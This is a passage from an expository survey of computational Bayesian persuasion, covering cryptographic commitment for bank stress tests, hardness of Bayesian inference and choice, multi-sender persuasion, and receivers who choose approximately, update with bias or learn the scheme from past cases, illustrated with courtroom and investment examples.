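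Suppose that 60 of 100 banks are sound and 40 are weak, and that depositors withdraw their money if they think a bank is more than 25% likely to be weak. With no information, they withdraw from all 100. With full disclosure, they withdraw from the 40 weak ones. The regulator can instead announce that he will pass every sound bank and toss a fair coin to decide whether to pass each weak one. On average 80 banks pass, 20 of them weak, so a bank that passes is exactly 25% likely to be weak, and depositors withdraw only from the 20 that fail.

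When the regulator sees a weak bank fail the toss, he would like to spare it. A cryptographic certificate can stop him from lying by proving that the published result came from the announced procedure. But Azar points out that a regulator who sees the results first can withhold the ones he dislikes, and every result he publishes will still have a valid certificate. If he can also repeat the test, the scheme no longer works. With one extra toss for each bank that fails, 30 weak banks pass instead of 20. A third of the banks that pass are then weak, so depositors who expect this withdraw from every bank that passes.

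Withholding results without repeating the test does less harm in this example, because depositors treat a missing result as a failure if they know that every bank took the test. Withholding becomes a problem if a result may be missing for innocent reasons, such as a postponed test.

Azar's remedy is to keep the result from the regulator until the depositors have it. In the ideal version, a trusted mediator shows the sender the state, draws the signal according to the announced scheme and gives it only to the receiver, so the sender cannot act on the draw. Azar calls this Receiver-Private Certified Bayesian Persuasion, and proves that any protocol that achieves it without a mediator is equivalent in cryptographic power to secure two-party computation, a general technique that lets two parties jointly compute something from private inputs while each learns only the output meant for them.

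The proof uses a simpler tool called random oblivious transfer. The sender gets two random strings, and the receiver gets one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The sender doesn't learn which string the receiver has, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. This is a persuasion problem of Azar's kind, where the state is the pair of strings and the scheme is to toss a coin and reveal the string it picks. Anyone who can run every persuasion scheme in this private way can therefore run random oblivious transfer.

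In the other direction, the two strings can serve as pads for encrypting messages. Suppose the sender has messages 0 and 1, and the receiver wants message 0 but holds pad 1. She tells him to swap the pads, so he encrypts message 0 with pad 1 and message 1 with pad 0, and sends her both. She can decrypt only message 0. He doesn't know which pad she holds, and she would make the same request if she held pad 0 and wanted message 1, so he cannot tell which message she wanted. Cryptographers proved in the 1980s that such private choices are enough to build secure computation of any efficient function, including the one the mediator computes.

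Protocols for oblivious transfer rely on problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers or certain lattice problems. If the regulator could solve these problems, the protocol would no longer hide the draw from him. Azar concludes that computational hardness, usually an obstacle to good institutions, makes the sender's promise credible here. If both sides follow the protocol, their payoffs differ only negligibly from those in the Kamenica–Gentzkow model, so the regulator regains the classical optimum but does not exceed it. Without any way to commit, he could not prevent withdrawals from any of the 100 banks.

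The problem is defined to require secrecy from the sender, so the theorem does not show that every credible promise needs cryptography. If depositors know that each bank gets exactly one toss and that the result is due on a certain day, a certificate may be enough. An independent office that publishes results automatically could also work, if depositors trust it.

### What the protocol cannot force

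The protocol does not check whether the balance sheet is true. A bank that enters false figures still gets a certified draw based on them, so auditors or supervisors have to authenticate the figures. The protocol also does not stop a regulator who knows that a bank is weak from hinting at it in a speech.

The protocol cannot make anyone take part, so Azar analyses a version in which the sender sees the state and then decides whether to continue. The receiver can see if he stops. The sender can base this decision on the bank's condition but not on the test result, because the protocol draws the result only after he agrees to continue. A regulator who stopped the test for every weak bank would reveal which banks were weak and cause 40 runs instead of 20.

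Earlier attempts to replace mediators with cryptography had trouble with players who quit. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in 2000 that two computationally bounded players can use a cryptographic protocol in place of a mediator who recommends moves to them, but punishing a player who deviates from their protocol may also hurt the punisher. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, proved that for some two-player games every such protocol depends on empty threats of this kind.

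Halpern and colleagues avoid empty threats when the players only want to choose at random among several equilibria. One player seals a number, the other names a number, and the first then reveals hers. The sum determines which equilibrium they play. The first player learns the sum before the other does and can refuse to reveal her number if she dislikes the result, much like the regulator who has seen the coin. If she refuses, they play whichever equilibrium is worst for her, and because it is an equilibrium, the other player is willing to carry out the punishment. When a regulator stops the test, depositors can punish the regulator only by withdrawing their money, and if a technical fault stopped the test, they may cause a run on a sound bank.

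## Receivers whose own decision is hard to compute

Even when messages are not encrypted, a receiver can lack the computing power to respond optimally. She has to work out what the message implies about the state and then find the best action given that belief. The judge in the courtroom example does both easily, but either task can be infeasible for other receivers.

### Working out what to believe

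The auditor with 60 invoices could not compute her probability exactly, but she could estimate it well by simulation. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) describes a setting in which even a rough estimate can be too hard to compute, although nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Each person in a network gets one private signal about whether the answer to a question is yes or no. In every round, each announces the answer she thinks more likely, based on her signal and what the people she listens to announced in earlier rounds.

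The first two rounds are easy, since everyone announces her own signal in the first and adds up the signals she has heard in the second. In the third round, she has to reason about people she cannot hear. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first and each signal is right two times in three, so that every yes doubles the odds of yes and every no halves them. Ann's own signal is no. She listens to Bob and Cat, who both announced no and then switched to yes. Each of them listens to two other people, so each must have heard two yeses. If they listen to the same two people, Ann knows of three noes and two yeses, and yes is 1/3 likely. If they listen to different people, she knows of three noes and four yeses, and yes is 2/3 likely.

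If Bob had announced yes both times, Ann could have concluded only that at least one of his two sources said yes. Many overlapping hints like this can be hard to combine. Finding the smallest group that includes at least one person from every pair on a list is the vertex cover problem, and it is NP-hard even to tell whether 85% of the people are enough or whether it takes 99.9%. Hazła and colleagues turn any such list into a network in which one person should be almost certain of yes in the first case and almost certain of no in the second. Simulation does not help that person, who would have to discard every simulated history that conflicts with what they have heard, and in a large network hardly any would be left.

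This error can be large, since the person in this network can favor one answer when the evidence makes the other nearly certain. Hazła and colleagues do not claim that such networks are common, though. They also give an efficient method for networks in which everyone hears her sources' sources directly, so that she doesn't have to infer anything about hidden people. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved a similar hardness result about someone who acts repeatedly in a changing world that she sees only in part. Computing the best payoff she can expect is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That result does not extend to approximate answers.

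Even a recommendation the receiver trusts may not spare her this work, because the obedience constraints assume that the sender is her only source. If she also hears from other people, some of whom have heard from the sender, she is in the same position as Ann.

### Finding the best action

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks whether a receiver with the right posterior can act on it when she has many decisions to make at once, like an investor who trades dozens of assets. He assumes only that nobody can quickly solve problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Suppose her preferences treat all the decisions alike, as an investor's do when a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another. Then maximising expected utility is NP-hard unless her utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. An investor who cares about her total income meets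 this condition only if she is risk neutral.

Risk aversion can make separate decisions depend on each other. For example, thirty firms might each offer a choice of two bonds, one that pays a fixed sum if the year is wet and one that pays the same sum if it is dry. Both kinds of year are equally likely. A risk-neutral investor can take either bond from each firm. A risk-averse investor wants the same total in both kinds of year, so she has to split the thirty firms' payouts into two groups with equal sums. The recruitment agency faced the same problem with its certificates.

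Camara also covers preferences that treat decisions differently, which can be tractable if the decisions interact only to a limited extent. For example, someone might plan her sunscreen and her winter coat separately for each place she could live, and then choose the place. People tend to break up large decisions in this way, which economists call choice bracketing. Camara shows that anyone who maximises expected utility in polynomial time must choose as if she did the same.

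One can object that the investor can easily find two nearly equal groups and loses almost nothing by settling for them. Camara replies to a general version of this objection in *Tractable Choice* (2023). He says that a method that solves 99% of cases within a minute and settles for something worse in the rest may be perfectly reasonable, but it is not rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. He also proves that, for many objectives, no polynomial-time method can both guarantee a fixed share of the best payoff and make choices that maximise the expected value of some utility function. Methods that drop the second requirement can guarantee at least half of the best payoff.

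If a bounded receiver uses one of these methods, there may be no slightly different payoffs that would make an ideal receiver behave as she does. In that case, the sender can't just solve the usual linear program with adjusted payoffs and has to know how she searches.

### Advice that beats the receiver's own search

Suppose that the receiver is packing a bag that holds 10 kilos and can choose from five items.

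| Item | Weight | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5.5 |
| C | 5 | 5.5 |
| D | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

She uses a greedy rule, which takes the item with the highest worth per kilo, then the next highest that fits, and so on. She takes A, and no other item fits in the remaining 4 kilos, so her bag is worth 7. The sender earns a commission of 1 on each of D and E. He recommends taking both, which fills the bag and is worth 8 to her. If she compares his advice only with her own choice, she accepts, and he earns 2.

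The sender in this example has no private information. An ideal receiver would take B and C, worth 11, whatever he said, so the classical optimum is zero and his whole commission comes from her poor search. The upper bound on what unreadable signals can achieve does not apply here, because it assumes that no other quick rule does noticeably better than the receiver's own.

His commission shrinks as her search improves. If she tries replacing one recommended item, she swaps D for B, her bag is worth 9.5, and he earns 1. If she makes two swaps, she reaches B and C, and he earns nothing. She could not have reached B and C this way from her own choice, because replacing A with any single item makes the bag worse. The advice was designed to sell D and E, but if she makes two swaps it leaves her with a bag worth 11, compared with 7 if she never hears it.

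She could try every combination of five items but not of a hundred, where she could instead use the approximation scheme for loading a lorry. Here, a guarantee of coming within 10% of the best bag would rule out any bag worth less than 9.9, leaving only B and C together. For problems without a good approximation scheme, the sender has more room to influence her choice. If no efficient method guarantees more than half of the best payoff, then in some cases her own search leaves her not far above half, and she will prefer any advice that does better.

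### When the actions are sets or paths

Fujii and Sakaue (2021), in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, study problems where the receiver's search is easy but the sender's is hard, unlike in the bag example, where the sender's job was easy. The receiver's action is a combination, such as a portfolio of at most five stocks, a committee with one member from each group, a set of power lines that connects every customer, or a route through a city. Dughmi listed such problems as open in his 2017 survey.

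If the value of a portfolio is the sum of the values of its stocks, a receiver who knows the expected returns can pick the five stocks with the highest. This greedy rule also finds the best committee and the best set of power lines, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best route. The greedy rule can fail for packing a bag because the items have different weights. The sender, however, has to choose which beliefs to create, and his linear program has an unknown for each pair of state and portfolio. With 50 stocks, there are 2,118,760 portfolios of five and about 4.5 trillion obedience constraints.

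Fujii and Sakaue prove that this size makes the sender's problem hard even to approximate. For portfolios, committees and power lines, it is NP-hard to guarantee the sender any fixed share of his best payoff. For routes, where both sides want to keep costs down, it is NP-hard to guarantee that his cost stays within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible. The committee result follows from the hardness of public persuasion, because a receiver who picks one candidate from each of 30 pairs makes 30 separate choices based on a single signal, as 30 voters would after a public announcement. The proofs for the other cases start from the problem of telling whether most of the equations in a linear system can hold at once or only a small fraction can.

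If there are few states, the problem becomes easy for everything except routes. With two states, the receiver's belief is a single number, and her ranking of any two stocks changes at most once as it goes from 0 to 1. Fifty stocks form 1,225 pairs, so she can have at most 1,226 different rankings, and at most 1,226 portfolios can ever be her best choice. The sender can drop all the others from his program. In general, the number of rankings grows as a power of the number of stocks, and the exponent rises with the number of states. The method fails for routes because the number of routes that can be shortest for some belief may grow faster than any polynomial, even with two states.

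### Following all the advice or none

Fujii and Sakaue then weaken the obedience constraints. Their example is an investor who can either buy an investment trust, whose manager picks stocks for her, or build her own portfolio without the manager's information. She buys the trust if it does at least as well on average as her own best portfolio:

Σ μ(θ) · φ(θ,*a*) · *r*(θ,*a*) ≥ max over *b* of Σ μ(θ) · *r*(θ,*b*),

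where the sum on the left runs over all states and actions and the sum on the right runs over the states. This is coarse obedience. Instead of testing each recommendation against every other action, she compares following all the advice with one fixed alternative. The client with the encrypted orders was in the same position, because she could not tell one order from another.

This example of what the sender gains is adapted from *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019). A firm knows which of 100 markets are easy to enter (30 of them) and which are hard (70). In each market, a rival can enter, stay out or propose a partnership. Entering earns her 2 in an easy market and −2 in a hard one, a partnership earns her 1 in an easy market and 0 in a hard one, and staying out earns her nothing. The firm gains 1 when she stays out, loses 1 when she enters, and neither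 gains nor loses from a partnership. Without advice from the firm, she would propose partnerships everywhere and earn 30.

If she has to agree in advance to follow the firm's advice, the firm can recommend a partnership in every easy market and staying out of every hard one. She earns 30, the same as without advice, and stays out of 70 markets. If she can decide after each recommendation, this scheme fails, because she would know that the firm recommends partnerships only in easy markets and would enter them all. The firm then has to recommend partnerships in 15 hard markets too, so she stays out of only 55. In another example from the same paper, the gap between agreeing in advance and deciding after each recommendation grows without limit.

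Coarse obedience also makes the sender's problem much easier. As with symmetric payoffs, there is only one constraint, so a single weight on the receiver's payoff is enough. Fujii and Sakaue show that the sender can compute a nearly optimal scheme whenever he can find the combination with the highest weighted sum of the two payoffs in each state. For portfolios, he only has to sort the stocks by the weighted sum, and for routes, he only needs a shortest-path algorithm. If extra items bring him diminishing returns, he can get about 63% of the optimum. The problem can still be hard when receivers interact. Celli and colleagues study a game in which receivers with independent action types move in turn. They find a polynomial-time method for two receivers but prove that the problem is NP-hard with three.

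Coarse obedience may be the only protection for a receiver who cannot search. It guarantees that the advice is no worse on average than the best she could do without it, and she can check this against a record of past returns without understanding the recommendations. But if her own best action is hard to find, she will compare the advice with the best action she did find. The sender in the bag example then only has to match 7, although an ideal receiver would require 11.

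A little searching can restore the receiver's full protection. An investor who knows the expected returns after seeing a recommended portfolio of five stocks can test every exchange of one stock for another, which takes 225 comparisons. If no exchange helps, she already holds the best portfolio. The coarse constraint is therefore too weak for an investor who can see the trust's holdings and trade. It fits one who cannot see what the manager buys or has signed away the right to change it. The same test protects the receiver less in the bag example, where no single exchange improves A even though A is worth 4 less than the best bag.

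### Several senders at once

A receiver with several senders has more information to combine, and the senders also have to take each other into account. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models several senders who all see the state, announce their schemes at the same time and draw their signals independently. For example, the receiver could be a driver who works for two ride-hailing firms, each of which wants her to take its own orders.

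Adding a police laboratory to the courtroom example shows the difficulty. Of 1,600 defendants, 480 are guilty. The laboratory reports a match for three-quarters of the guilty and a quarter of the innocent. The judge thinks guilt is 56% likely after a match and 12.5% likely without one. The prosecutor does not see the laboratory's result, so he cannot tailor his report to it. His best scheme is to issue a strong report on 120 guilty and 40 innocent defendants and a weak one on everyone else. After a strong report the judge convicts even without a match, and after a weak one she convicts only with a match. He gets 700 convictions, or just under 44%, compared with 60% without the laboratory.

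When the other sender has many possible signals, the prosecutor in effect publicly addresses many judges with different beliefs. Hossain and colleagues use this to prove that computing a sender's best response to another's fixed scheme is NP-hard. Their proof needs only two senders but many states and actions, and it rules out efficient approximation only to within an error of one over the sixth power of the number of states. With 10 states, that error is one in a million, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient method with an error of 1%. According to *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), it is still open whether the problem is hard for a receiver with only two actions, like the judge.

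Hossain and colleagues assume that the receiver is a perfect Bayesian and prove nothing about the hardness of her decision. Her computation is easy in their model when the states can be listed. She multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probabilities of the signals she received, given that state, and then compares her actions. This would become hard in the ways described above if there were too many states to list or if the advisers had been listening to one another.

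They also study Nash equilibria among the senders. If the receiver has a unique best action in every state and the senders have enough signals, there is an equilibrium in which she always learns that action. For example, suppose there are nine actions, arranged in three rows and three columns, and three senders with three signals each. One sender reports the row, another the column, and the third the sum of the row and column numbers, minus 3 if the sum is more than 3. Any two of these reports determine the action, so if one sender announces a different scheme, the receiver can rely on the other two.

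Other equilibria can be worse for the receiver. In one of their examples, each of two senders cares only about his own question. Each misleads her on that question, much as the prosecutor does, and gets his favourite action 30% of the time instead of 15%. Her expected payoff is 0.4, compared with 1 if she learned the truth and 0.2 if she learned nothing.

Under narrow conditions, finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game, where one always exists but nobody knows a fast way to find it. In the proof, the receiver gets zero whatever she does, and she breaks ties according to a table that reproduces an arbitrary game between the senders, with their signals as the moves. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), a paper on persuasion by AI advisers, summarises this as hardness "in general", which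 leaves out that the proof depends on the receiver having ties and on how she breaks them.

Hossain and colleagues offer an algorithm for finding a local equilibrium, a weaker goal that requires only that no sender gain from a small change to his scheme. They train a neural network to predict the senders' payoffs, which jump whenever the receiver changes her decision, and then adjust the schemes step by step. They check the result by trying random changes of up to 0.005 in each probability. On randomly generated problems, the schemes they found typically gave every sender a higher payoff than full disclosure would. A sender might still gain from a large change, which this check cannot detect.

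Independent sources can also work for the same designer. In *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026), a vendor wants a buyer to adopt a system built from several suppliers' components, and each supplier tests only its own. The buyer adds up the components' expected values and buys if the total is high enough. Suppose there are two components, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −2, and she buys if the expected total is at least 0. A single tester who saw both could make her buy 75% of the time by revealing only whether both are bad. Separate testers can make her buy at most 60% of the time. To do this, one tester reveals nothing, so that component's expected value stays at −½. The other praises every good component and one in five bad ones, so a praised component has an expected value of ½.

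Jia and colleagues prove that for any number of independent components, if the single tester achieves a probability of *q*, separate testers can achieve at least *q*²/36. The square is unavoidable even with two components. The vendor loses because his testers cannot coordinate, while the buyer only has to add. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) covers rival senders who each see a different part of the state. The receiver can commit to a randomised rule for acting on their signals that makes truth-telling an equilibrium and still gives her the highest possible payoff.

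## Receivers who choose approximately or misjudge evidence

The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting after an incriminating report, so a slight misjudgment can lead her to acquit.

Suppose the judge is a little sceptical of reports and moves only four-fifths of the way from her prior of 30% to the correct posterior. A report that should leave her at 50% then leaves her at 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46%, and she acquits. The scheme that would have won 60 convictions in 100 cases now wins none. The prosecutor can fix this by making the report stronger. If the correct posterior is 55%, her belief is 6% + 44% = 50%, and she convicts. He can send this report for all 30 guilty defendants and about 24.5 innocent ones, so he gets about 54.5 convictions.

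A prosecutor who wants to be sure of a conviction must also aim for a posterior of 55% if the judge updates perfectly but chooses carelessly. Suppose the judge may give any verdict that is less than 0.1 worse for her than the best one. At a posterior of *p*, convicting is worth *p* to her and acquitting is worth 1 − *p*, so she might acquit at any posterior below 55%.

The prosecutor could also be mistaken. If he believes the judge's prior is 30% and it is really 29%, the classical report raises her belief in guilt to only 48.8%, and she acquits.

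The judge benefits from both weaknesses if the prosecutor allows for them. Of every 100 defendants, she convicts 30 who are guilty and 24.5 who are innocent and acquits the other 45.5, so she is right in 75.5 cases, compared with 70 for a perfect Bayesian. If the prosecutor keeps his old scheme, the sceptical judge acquits everyone and is right in 70.

### Any action that is nearly best

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, study the general version of the careless judge's problem. The receiver may take any action whose expected payoff is within a given tolerance of the best. The sender wants the scheme that maximizes his expected payoff when she always picks whichever of these actions is worst for him. This pessimistic rule also covers cases where the sender is slightly wrong about her prior or payoffs.

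A sender loses nothing by only recommending actions to a perfect Bayesian, but can lose when the receiver chooses approximately. Suppose the receiver has to open one of two doors. A prize is equally likely to be behind either, except that one time in a thousand there is no prize. She and the sender each get 1 if she finds it, and she tolerates any expected loss smaller than 1. If she is certain that the prize is on the left, she would lose the full 1 by opening the door on the right, so she opens the left. If she has any doubt, her expected loss from opening the wrong door is slightly less than 1, and she may open it. A sender who only recommends doors must leave such doubt after at least one recommendation, because one of them must also be sent when there is no prize.

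With only two signals, "left" and "right", the sender has to use one of them when there is no prize. That signal then leaves some doubt, so he can count on the receiver finding the prize only about half the time. With a third signal, "no prize", the other two leave no doubt, and she finds the prize 999 times in 1,000. This receiver is extremely careless, since a tolerance of 1 is as large as the whole range of payoffs, but the example shows that a sender may need more signals than there are actions.

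Merging two signals with the same best action can add to the set of actions the receiver might take. Yang and Zhang prove that merging is safe if the two signals also have the same set of nearly best actions. The sender therefore needs at most one signal for each combination of a best action and a set that contains it, or *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ signals for *n* actions. The judge's two verdicts give four signals, ten actions give 5,120 and thirty give about 16 billion. The sender can find the exact optimum with a linear program over these signals when there are few actions.

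He can also solve problems with many actions if there are few states, for much the same reason as with Fujii and Sakaue's portfolios. With two states, the receiver's best action and her set of nearly best actions change only at beliefs where two actions are equally good or differ by exactly the tolerance. With thirty actions, there are at most 1,800 such points, so at most about 1,800 of the 16 billion signals can arise. The algorithm starts from the receiver's prior and searches outwards, adding or removing one nearly best action at a time and using a small linear program to check whether any belief is consistent with the result. The exponent in the running time again rises with the number of states.

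With many states and many actions, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. The proof starts from a puzzle about a list of integers, say twenty, that add up to zero. The puzzle is to determine whether some ten of them also add up to zero. Each integer is a state, and all are equally likely. The receiver can make two kinds of guess about which integer is the true one. She will consider a guess of the first kind if she gives some integer more than a 10% chance, and the sender then gets nothing. She will consider a guess of the second kind about any integer she thinks possible, and this lowers the sender's payoff if that integer has less than a 10% chance. To avoid both losses, he has to leave her with exactly ten integers at 10% each. She can also bet on whether their average is positive or negative, which lowers his payoff unless the average is zero. He can therefore get a payoff of one half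 only if the puzzle has a solution.

If the receiver were a perfect Bayesian, the sender could solve the same problem using a linear program with only 840 unknowns. The receiver's carelessness makes the sender's problem hard to compute.

Yang and Zhang also give a quasi-polynomial-time approximation scheme. Like the method of Cheng and colleagues for games, it approximates every belief by the average of a modest sample of states. But here a small error in the receiver's payoffs could add one more to the set of actions that are nearly best for her and change the outcome completely, so the scheme approximates only the sender's payoffs and keeps the receiver's comparisons exact. It is far too slow to use. For ten actions and an error of 0.1, the bound on the number of signals is the number of states raised to a power of about 3,700.

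### When carelessness costs the sender little

The judge's tolerance of 0.1 lost the prosecutor only 5.5 convictions in 100. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) identifies a condition under which the loss is always limited. The receiver must have a single best action in every state, and every action must be the single best one in some state. The courtroom meets this condition because conviction is right for the guilty and acquittal for the innocent.

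Under this condition, the sender can repair any scheme by mixing in some honesty. With a small probability, he sets the scheme aside and recommends whatever is best for the receiver in the actual state. This makes every recommendation strictly better for her than the alternatives. For the careless judge, the prosecutor has to tell the plain truth about 18% of the time, which lowers the number of innocent defendants he incriminates from 30 to 24.5 in every 100. The sender's loss is at most

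γ / (μ_min · Δ) + δ,

where γ is the receiver's tolerance, δ is the probability that she does something even worse than the tolerance allows, μ_min is the prior probability of the least likely state, and Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats another in any state. (Payoffs lie between 0 and 1.)

The same expression limits what the sender can gain if the receiver's mistakes all favor him. Any scheme that works on a careless receiver also works on a perfect one once enough honesty is mixed in. The mixed scheme cannot beat the classical optimum, and its payoff to the sender is close to the original scheme's. In the courtroom, a judge who convicts whenever doing so lowers her expected payoff by at most 0.1 will convict at a posterior of 45%, giving the prosecutor 66.7 convictions.

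For the judge, the formula allows a change of up to a third in either direction, while the actual changes are 5.5 and 6.7 points. The formula can still be useful when there are many states, because the proof needs only the probability that each action is the best one. With 30 independent facts, the least likely state has a probability of at most one in a billion, but a problem with a billion states and two verdicts is no worse than the courtroom if each verdict is right reasonably often.

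Without the condition, even a tiny tolerance can leave the sender with nothing. Suppose half of a shop's customers need a famous brand and the other half don't care which brand they buy. The shop earns 1 when a customer who doesn't care buys its own brand, and nothing otherwise. If the shop tells customers which group they belong to, and they break ties in its favour, it earns 1/2 on average. But its own brand is never better for anyone, so customers can always buy the famous one without being worse off, and the shop may earn nothing whatever it tells them. The condition also excludes actions that are best only under uncertainty, such as holding bonds, which an investor would sell if she knew which share was going to rise.

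Where the condition holds and the tolerance is small, the NP-hardness of the exact problem matters less, because the sender can solve the ordinary linear program for a perfectly Bayesian receiver and then reveal the true state with some probability, which requires no further search. Chen and Lin use the same method for a receiver who learns by trial and error, although the upper limit on the sender's gain does not apply to such a receiver.

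### Choices with random noise

Tolerance says which mistakes a receiver might make, but nothing about how often she makes them. The quantal response model, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, apply it to a receiver with two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected payoffs are *v*₀ and *v*₁. She takes action 1, the one the sender wants, with probability

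1 / (1 + exp(β(*v*₀ − *v*₁))).

The number β measures how rational the receiver is. At β = 0 she chooses each of the two actions with equal probability, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the better one.

A judge with β = 10 convicts half the time at even odds, so the classical scheme wins only 30 convictions in 100, the same as disclosing everything. The prosecutor does best with reports that make guilt about 62% likely. He then incriminates 48 defendants in 100, and she convicts 92% of them, or 44. Her verdicts are correct in about 81 cases in 100. A noisy receiver can also help the sender. If only 10 defendants in 100 were guilty, the classical optimum would be 20 convictions, but a judge who tossed a coin would convict 50.

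With a noisy receiver, it also matters what the sender reveals about the defendants he doesn't incriminate. Suppose 100 of them are 40% likely to be guilty and 100 are certainly innocent. A perfect Bayesian acquits all 200 whether or not the sender separates the two groups. If he separates them, the judge with β = 10 convicts about 12 of the first group. If he lumps them together, she considers each 20% likely to be guilty and convicts about one in 400.

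Feng and colleagues prove that this holds for any sender who, like the prosecutor, cares only about the action. He should pool the strongest cases into one signal and reveal each weaker case separately, which they call censorship. A sender who only recommends actions also pools the weaker cases, and his payoff can be smaller than under censorship by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of states. If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, both schemes can fall short of the optimal payoff by such a factor.

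The sender may not know β. He could estimate it from the receiver's past choices, or from a language model that simulates her, but he can do reasonably well without it if he cares only about the action. Feng and colleagues prove that the best censorship scheme for a perfect Bayesian gives him at least half the payoff of the best scheme for the receiver's actual β. The optimal pool grows with β, so the pool for a perfect Bayesian includes every case that he would pool for a noisier receiver. After the pooled signal she is at worst indifferent, so she complies at least half the time. With β = 10, the scheme for a perfect Bayesian gets the prosecutor 30 convictions out of a possible 44.

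No such guarantee exists if the sender's payoff depends on the state. Even with two states, every scheme does arbitrarily badly relative to the best one for some problem and some value of β. If the sender knows β to within some factor, he can guarantee a share of the best payoff inversely proportional to that factor, at least with two states.

Chen and Lin show that their result also covers noisy choice. A judge with β = 1,000 chooses a verdict within 0.0076 of the best at least 99.9% of the time, so the prosecutor loses at most about 2.6 convictions in 100. For β = 10, their formula gives no useful limit on this loss.

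### Working out the scheme from past cases

All these receivers know the signaling scheme, but in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) the receiver has to infer it. The sender fixes a scheme and uses it in every round. The receiver sees the true state after each round and records it. When a signal arrives, she uses the share of each state among her past cases with that signal as her posterior and chooses the best action given that posterior.

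Suppose the judge has learned the truth about 100 defendants with incriminating reports. If the prosecutor uses the classical scheme, at least 50 of them turn out to be guilty only slightly more than half the time, so he gets about 32 convictions per 100 new defendants on average. A larger sample doesn't help him, because her estimate still falls below one half almost half the time. If he aims for a posterior of 55%, he gets about 47 convictions, and at 60% he gets about 49.

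Probine and colleagues bound the sender's loss after *k* rounds, compared with a receiver who knows the scheme, by

Σ √(*p*(*s*)/*k*) · *v*(*s*)/*d*(*s*),

where the sum runs over the signals, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of signal *s*. The quantity *v*(*s*) measures how uncertain the state is after the signal, and *d*(*s*) is the distance from the posterior to the nearest belief at which the receiver would change her action. The classical scheme puts the judge exactly at such a point, where *d*(*s*) is zero and the bound says nothing. With a posterior of 60% and 200 rounds, the bound allows a loss of about 24 convictions in 100, but the actual loss is about one. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to design than as a forecast. It favours schemes with few signals, because the receiver has to learn what each one means separately.

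Probine and colleagues construct examples in which every near-optimal scheme needs about as many signals as there are states, each of them rare. They show that persuasion requires more samples than leader–follower games, where a follower has to learn only how often a leader plays each action.

The best scheme for such a receiver is also harder to compute, because the sender would have to consider every record she might have, and the number of possible records is exponential in the number of states. Probine and colleagues avoid this by simulating her choices and adjusting the scheme step by step. Their other method optimises the scheme for a receiver who knows it but chooses with some noise, which likewise moves the posteriors away from the points where she would change her mind. The first method did best when the receiver had little experience. In an example with safety alerts, it produced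 schemes with fewer signals than the classical scheme and clearer differences between the citizens' best responses.

### Giving evidence too little weight

The sceptical judge follows a standard model of biased updating, in which the receiver's belief is

(1 − α) · prior + α · Bayesian posterior.

The sceptical judge's weight α was 0.8. Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang, among other economists, used this form to study receivers who update mistakenly in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2022). Chen and Lin treat errors in updating as another kind of approximate choice. If the receiver's probabilities are off by at most ε, she chooses an action within 2ε of the best. This explains why the sceptical judge and the careless judge both required a posterior of 55%. At that posterior the sceptic is off by 0.05, so her choice is within 0.1 of the best.

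Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, use the model for people who give too little weight to advice from an algorithm. One of their examples is a merchant who discounts an online marketplace's fraud warnings. For a receiver with two actions who starts at a prior μ and switches once her own belief reaches *q*, the Bayesian posterior has to reach μ + (*q* − μ)/α. In the courtroom this is 0.3 + 0.2/α:

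| Judge's weight α | Posterior needed | Convictions in 100 | Correct verdicts in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 43 | 87 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 31 | 99 |
| 0.2 | impossible | 0 | 70 |

The more sceptical the judge is, the more honest the prosecutor has to be. A sufficiently sceptical judge acquits everyone, because even conclusive proof would not persuade her.

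Scepticism can also help a sender. Suppose half of a health service's patients have a serious condition. The service wants them to see a specialist and the others to keep taking a pill. Each patient values the pill at 0.7 whatever her condition. She values the specialist at 1 if her condition is serious and 0 if it is mild, and stopping treatment at 0 if it is serious and 0.8 if it is mild. A perfect Bayesian who learns that her condition is mild stops taking the pill, so the service has to leave such patients in some doubt, and at best 93% of patients do what it wants. A patient with α = 0.6 who hears the same news still thinks the condition is serious with probability 20% and keeps taking the pill. The service can then tell everyone the truth, and all patients do what it wants.

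A known bias does not make the sender's problem harder to compute. Replace the bracket in the obedience constraint by

α[*r*(θ,*a*) − *r*(θ,*b*)] + (1 − α)[*r̄*(*a*) − *r̄*(*b*)],

where *r̄* is an action's expected payoff under the prior. The program is still linear and has the same size.

Pan and colleagues study a sender who doesn't know α but meets the same receiver many times. He can test a value of α by sending a report that would barely persuade a receiver with that bias and seeing whether she acts on it. Aiming for too low a posterior hurts him much more than aiming for one that is too high. With the judge at α = 0.8, a prosecutor who aims for a posterior of 57% gets 52.6 convictions per 100 cases instead of 54.5, but one who aims for 53% gets none.

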